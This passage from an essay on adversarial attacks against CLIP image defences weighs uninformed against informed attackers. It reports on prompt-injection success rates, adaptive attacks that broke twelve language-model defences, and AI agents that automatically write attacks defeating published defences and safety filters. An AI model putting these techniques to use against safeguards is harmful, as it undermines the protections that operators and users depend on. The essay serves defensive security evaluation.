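The first step is true, and it makes CLIP an easier target than many deployed models because anyone can compute CLIP's gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) dismisses gradient attacks on network intrusion detection systems, partly because a real attacker can't access the deployed model's gradients.

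The second step is true only in a narrow sense. An attacker may not know which defence a site runs, but can read about all the published ones. Malik and colleagues published the threshold and noise strengths for both of their gates. If a site is equally likely to run any of the nine CLIP defences compared earlier, the attacker's uncertainty, by Shannon's measure, is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The attacker could make one image for each defence and submit all nine.

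The third step doesn't follow even if the attacker has never heard of these defences. ATAC lost 46 points of accuracy when an uninformed attacker tried to make the model choose a specific wrong label instead of any label but the right one. The dishonest seller would probably choose that attack anyway, because the agent has to mistake the product for a specific thing.

In their June paper, Malik and colleagues gave a second reason. Their gate uses strong noise only to detect attacks, and the defence that follows works on the original image, so the gate's noise never reaches the image that CLIP classifies. But the gate still determines whether the defence acts, so an informed attacker has a strong reason to control the drift it measures.

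### Attackers who don't use gradients

People who defend commercial systems give a different argument for relaxing the standard. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at companies such as Meta and Norton, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Guessing and old tricks usually work and take less effort than optimising an input against a model. The paper concludes that few attackers will bother with optimisation, so defenders should spend their money on the attacks they face.

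In conference slides about the same work, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe looking for counterexamples. They found no adversarial examples among the real incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had not classified with confidence. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found decades-old evasion techniques.

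There are also doubts about the attacks cited on the other side. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics staged some of the well-known "real-world" cases without malice, so it isn't clear who would want to carry out such an attack.

This is reasonable evidence that most attacks are crude, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones don't happen, because an attack that succeeds unnoticed never reaches an incident database. The phishing sample also contained only pages near the detector's decision boundary, so it would have excluded any page that the model misclassified with great confidence, which an attack like PGD can cause. In their last slide on whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

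An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the same objection by pointing out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one at each step.

The argument also gives little support to the tests in the CLIP papers. If real attackers guess, they differ from the uninformed attacker in those tests, who computes gradients. That attacker knows how to run AutoAttack on CLIP but never considers whether the target has installed a published defence. Such people probably exist, since anyone can download a ready-made attack and run it without reading further. A defence that stops them has some value, and Apruzzese and colleagues explicitly see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge.

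They also describe conditions under which attackers would struggle to learn about a defence. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and the final decision may come late, so a spammer may not learn which layer caught the post. An attacker would find it hard to recover a hidden drift threshold in such a system, though mostly because of the other layers.

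### Changes that nobody can see

Gilmer and colleagues object to the small attack budget that both kinds of test share. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that people can't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. Viewers of a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model.

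They also argue that a pixel budget is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many pixel values by far more than 4/255.

If they are right, an informed test at 1/255 doesn't establish that a CLIP filter is secure either, because a harasser could crop the photograph, add a border or choose a different one. Carlini and colleagues give a partial answer in their 2019 guide, where small changes are only a minimum test. Passing that test proves little, but TTC failed it when the attacker knew about the defence. Web agents may also be a better example of an attack that needs small changes than any available in 2018, since a seller who alters a product picture wants human shoppers to see nothing odd, although the seller could accept a faint pattern.

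Gilmer and colleagues also discuss who moves first, which bears more directly on the dispute. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, considers this order key to a practical understanding of adversarial examples. If attackers commit to a method before the defender builds a detector, their images follow a fixed pattern, which the defender can learn to recognise from samples. If the defender builds the detector first, attackers can look for images that avoid the pattern it recognises.

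In the standard tests of TTC and FPT-Noise, the attacker moves first. The designers found and tested their measurements with images from standard attacks on static CLIP. This is a legitimate way to build a reactive defence, which its owner updates as attacks change, much as email providers update their spam filters. The owner would have to watch for new attacks, collect examples and choose new measurements. TTC and FPT-Noise have fixed settings and include no procedure for doing this.

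### Why publication changes the odds

Once a defence is public, attackers can prepare for it on their own computers, without sending the target any suspicious images. They also need to do this only once, because designers of CLIP defences like to use the same settings for every dataset, and many users will probably keep the defaults. An attack that beats those settings on one site should therefore work on the others. Writing the attack may take skill, but other attackers can then copy the code.

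Attackers can also try again. The security firm Gray Swan measured how often strong attacks got instructions past the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that Anthropic has since replaced. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Repeated attempts evidently work less well on some targets, so this calculation exaggerates the danger. But a defence that stops 95% of single attempts can still fail against most attackers who keep trying. A site that limits uploads, as Facebook's first layers do, gives them fewer attempts.

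It is still reasonable to measure accuracy against uninformed attackers. Evidence about today's attackers can support a true and useful claim about a particular set of images, such as "CLIP with this defence classifies 57% of images correctly after AutoAttack on undefended CLIP". But it can't support the claim that "this defence makes CLIP robust at 1/255", because that covers every image within the budget, including those that nobody has thought of making yet.

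An owner could choose a defence using results against both uninformed and informed attackers. At a budget of 1/255, Deng and colleagues measured 57% accuracy for FPT-Noise against an uninformed attacker, and 29% for the adversarially finetuned model FARE against an attacker who used FARE's own weights. The other two figures in this table are assumptions. Against an uninformed attacker, FARE might stay close to its clean accuracy of 50%, because images made to fool ordinary CLIP hardly affected it when LLaVA used it to caption photographs. FPT-Noise might keep 5% against an informed attacker.

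| | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FPT-Noise | 57% | 5% (assumed) |
| FARE | 49% (assumed) | 29% |

If a share *q* of attackers is informed, the two defences do equally well under attack when

57(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 49(1 − *q*) + 29*q*,

which gives *q* = 0.25. Above a quarter, FARE does better. If FPT-Noise kept 15% instead of 5%, the break-even share would be about 36%. FPT-Noise also classifies clean images better, by about eleven points, so an owner who rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer it even at a higher share. But *q* could rise quickly once someone releases a working attack, and the owner might not notice.

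### Twelve defences for language models

Designers of defences for language models have relied on similar tests, which overstated the protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defences. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop outsiders from hijacking the model through text it reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

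Against two of the defences, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried.

The twelve defences were not a random sample, and language models differ from image classifiers in many ways, so the 90% figure doesn't carry over to CLIP. But TTC and ATAC showed a similar gap between fixed and adapted attacks.

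Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs to justify assuming an informed attacker, and they also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They ask whether a defence works at all, and deliberately leave aside how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can break in a day isn't secure in the way that a cipher is. Apruzzese and colleagues would reply that a day on a cluster may cost more than a spammer wants to pay, so much of the disagreement is about money.

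### What it costs to build an attack

Researchers seldom report what an attack costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks, not optimising an adversarial example.

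AI systems are making that engineering easier. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break published image defences without human help. Their benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones written as exercises for students. A model gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real implementations. A combination of several AI agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises.

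In an earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and took less than an hour on one graphics card. The cheapest model broke 13% of the real defences, at a cost of about $4 for each one broken. Many failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. The best model in that version couldn't get 20 of the 51 programs into a form it could attack, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. CLIP defences are recent, so old code is unlikely to protect them. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones write much better code, so an attacker today could probably do better than 37%.

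AI agents have also begun to improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attacks on language models, mostly by recombining and tuning published ones. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, their best attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for more than 30 existing methods. Against a Meta model trained to resist hijacking, the figures were 100% and 82%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that agents can make many attempts in parallel, so they can succeed even if most attempts fail.

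The economic case for assuming an uninformed attacker is weaker when attacks are cheap to build. When adapting an attack to a defence took an expert several days, a spammer had good reason not to bother. If a model can do it for a few dollars, the spammer doesn't need to understand the defence or even read about it. In the early tests of AutoAdvExBench, giving a model the paper describing a defence as well as its code didn't help, and sometimes made the model do worse.

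Keeping the code secret may still help, because the models in AutoAdvExBench always had the code of the defences they attacked. An owner who writes a new gate, never releases it and limits how often anyone can query the system would force attackers to work from its answers alone. That could delay them, as with the secret ciphers. Sites that run TTC or ReACT-CLIP can't do this, because those designs are already public. But designers can use the same agents that attackers use. *Claudini* recommends that everyone who proposes a defence first run an automated search for attacks on it. Such a search would cost less than a lunch for the designers of the next CLIP detector.
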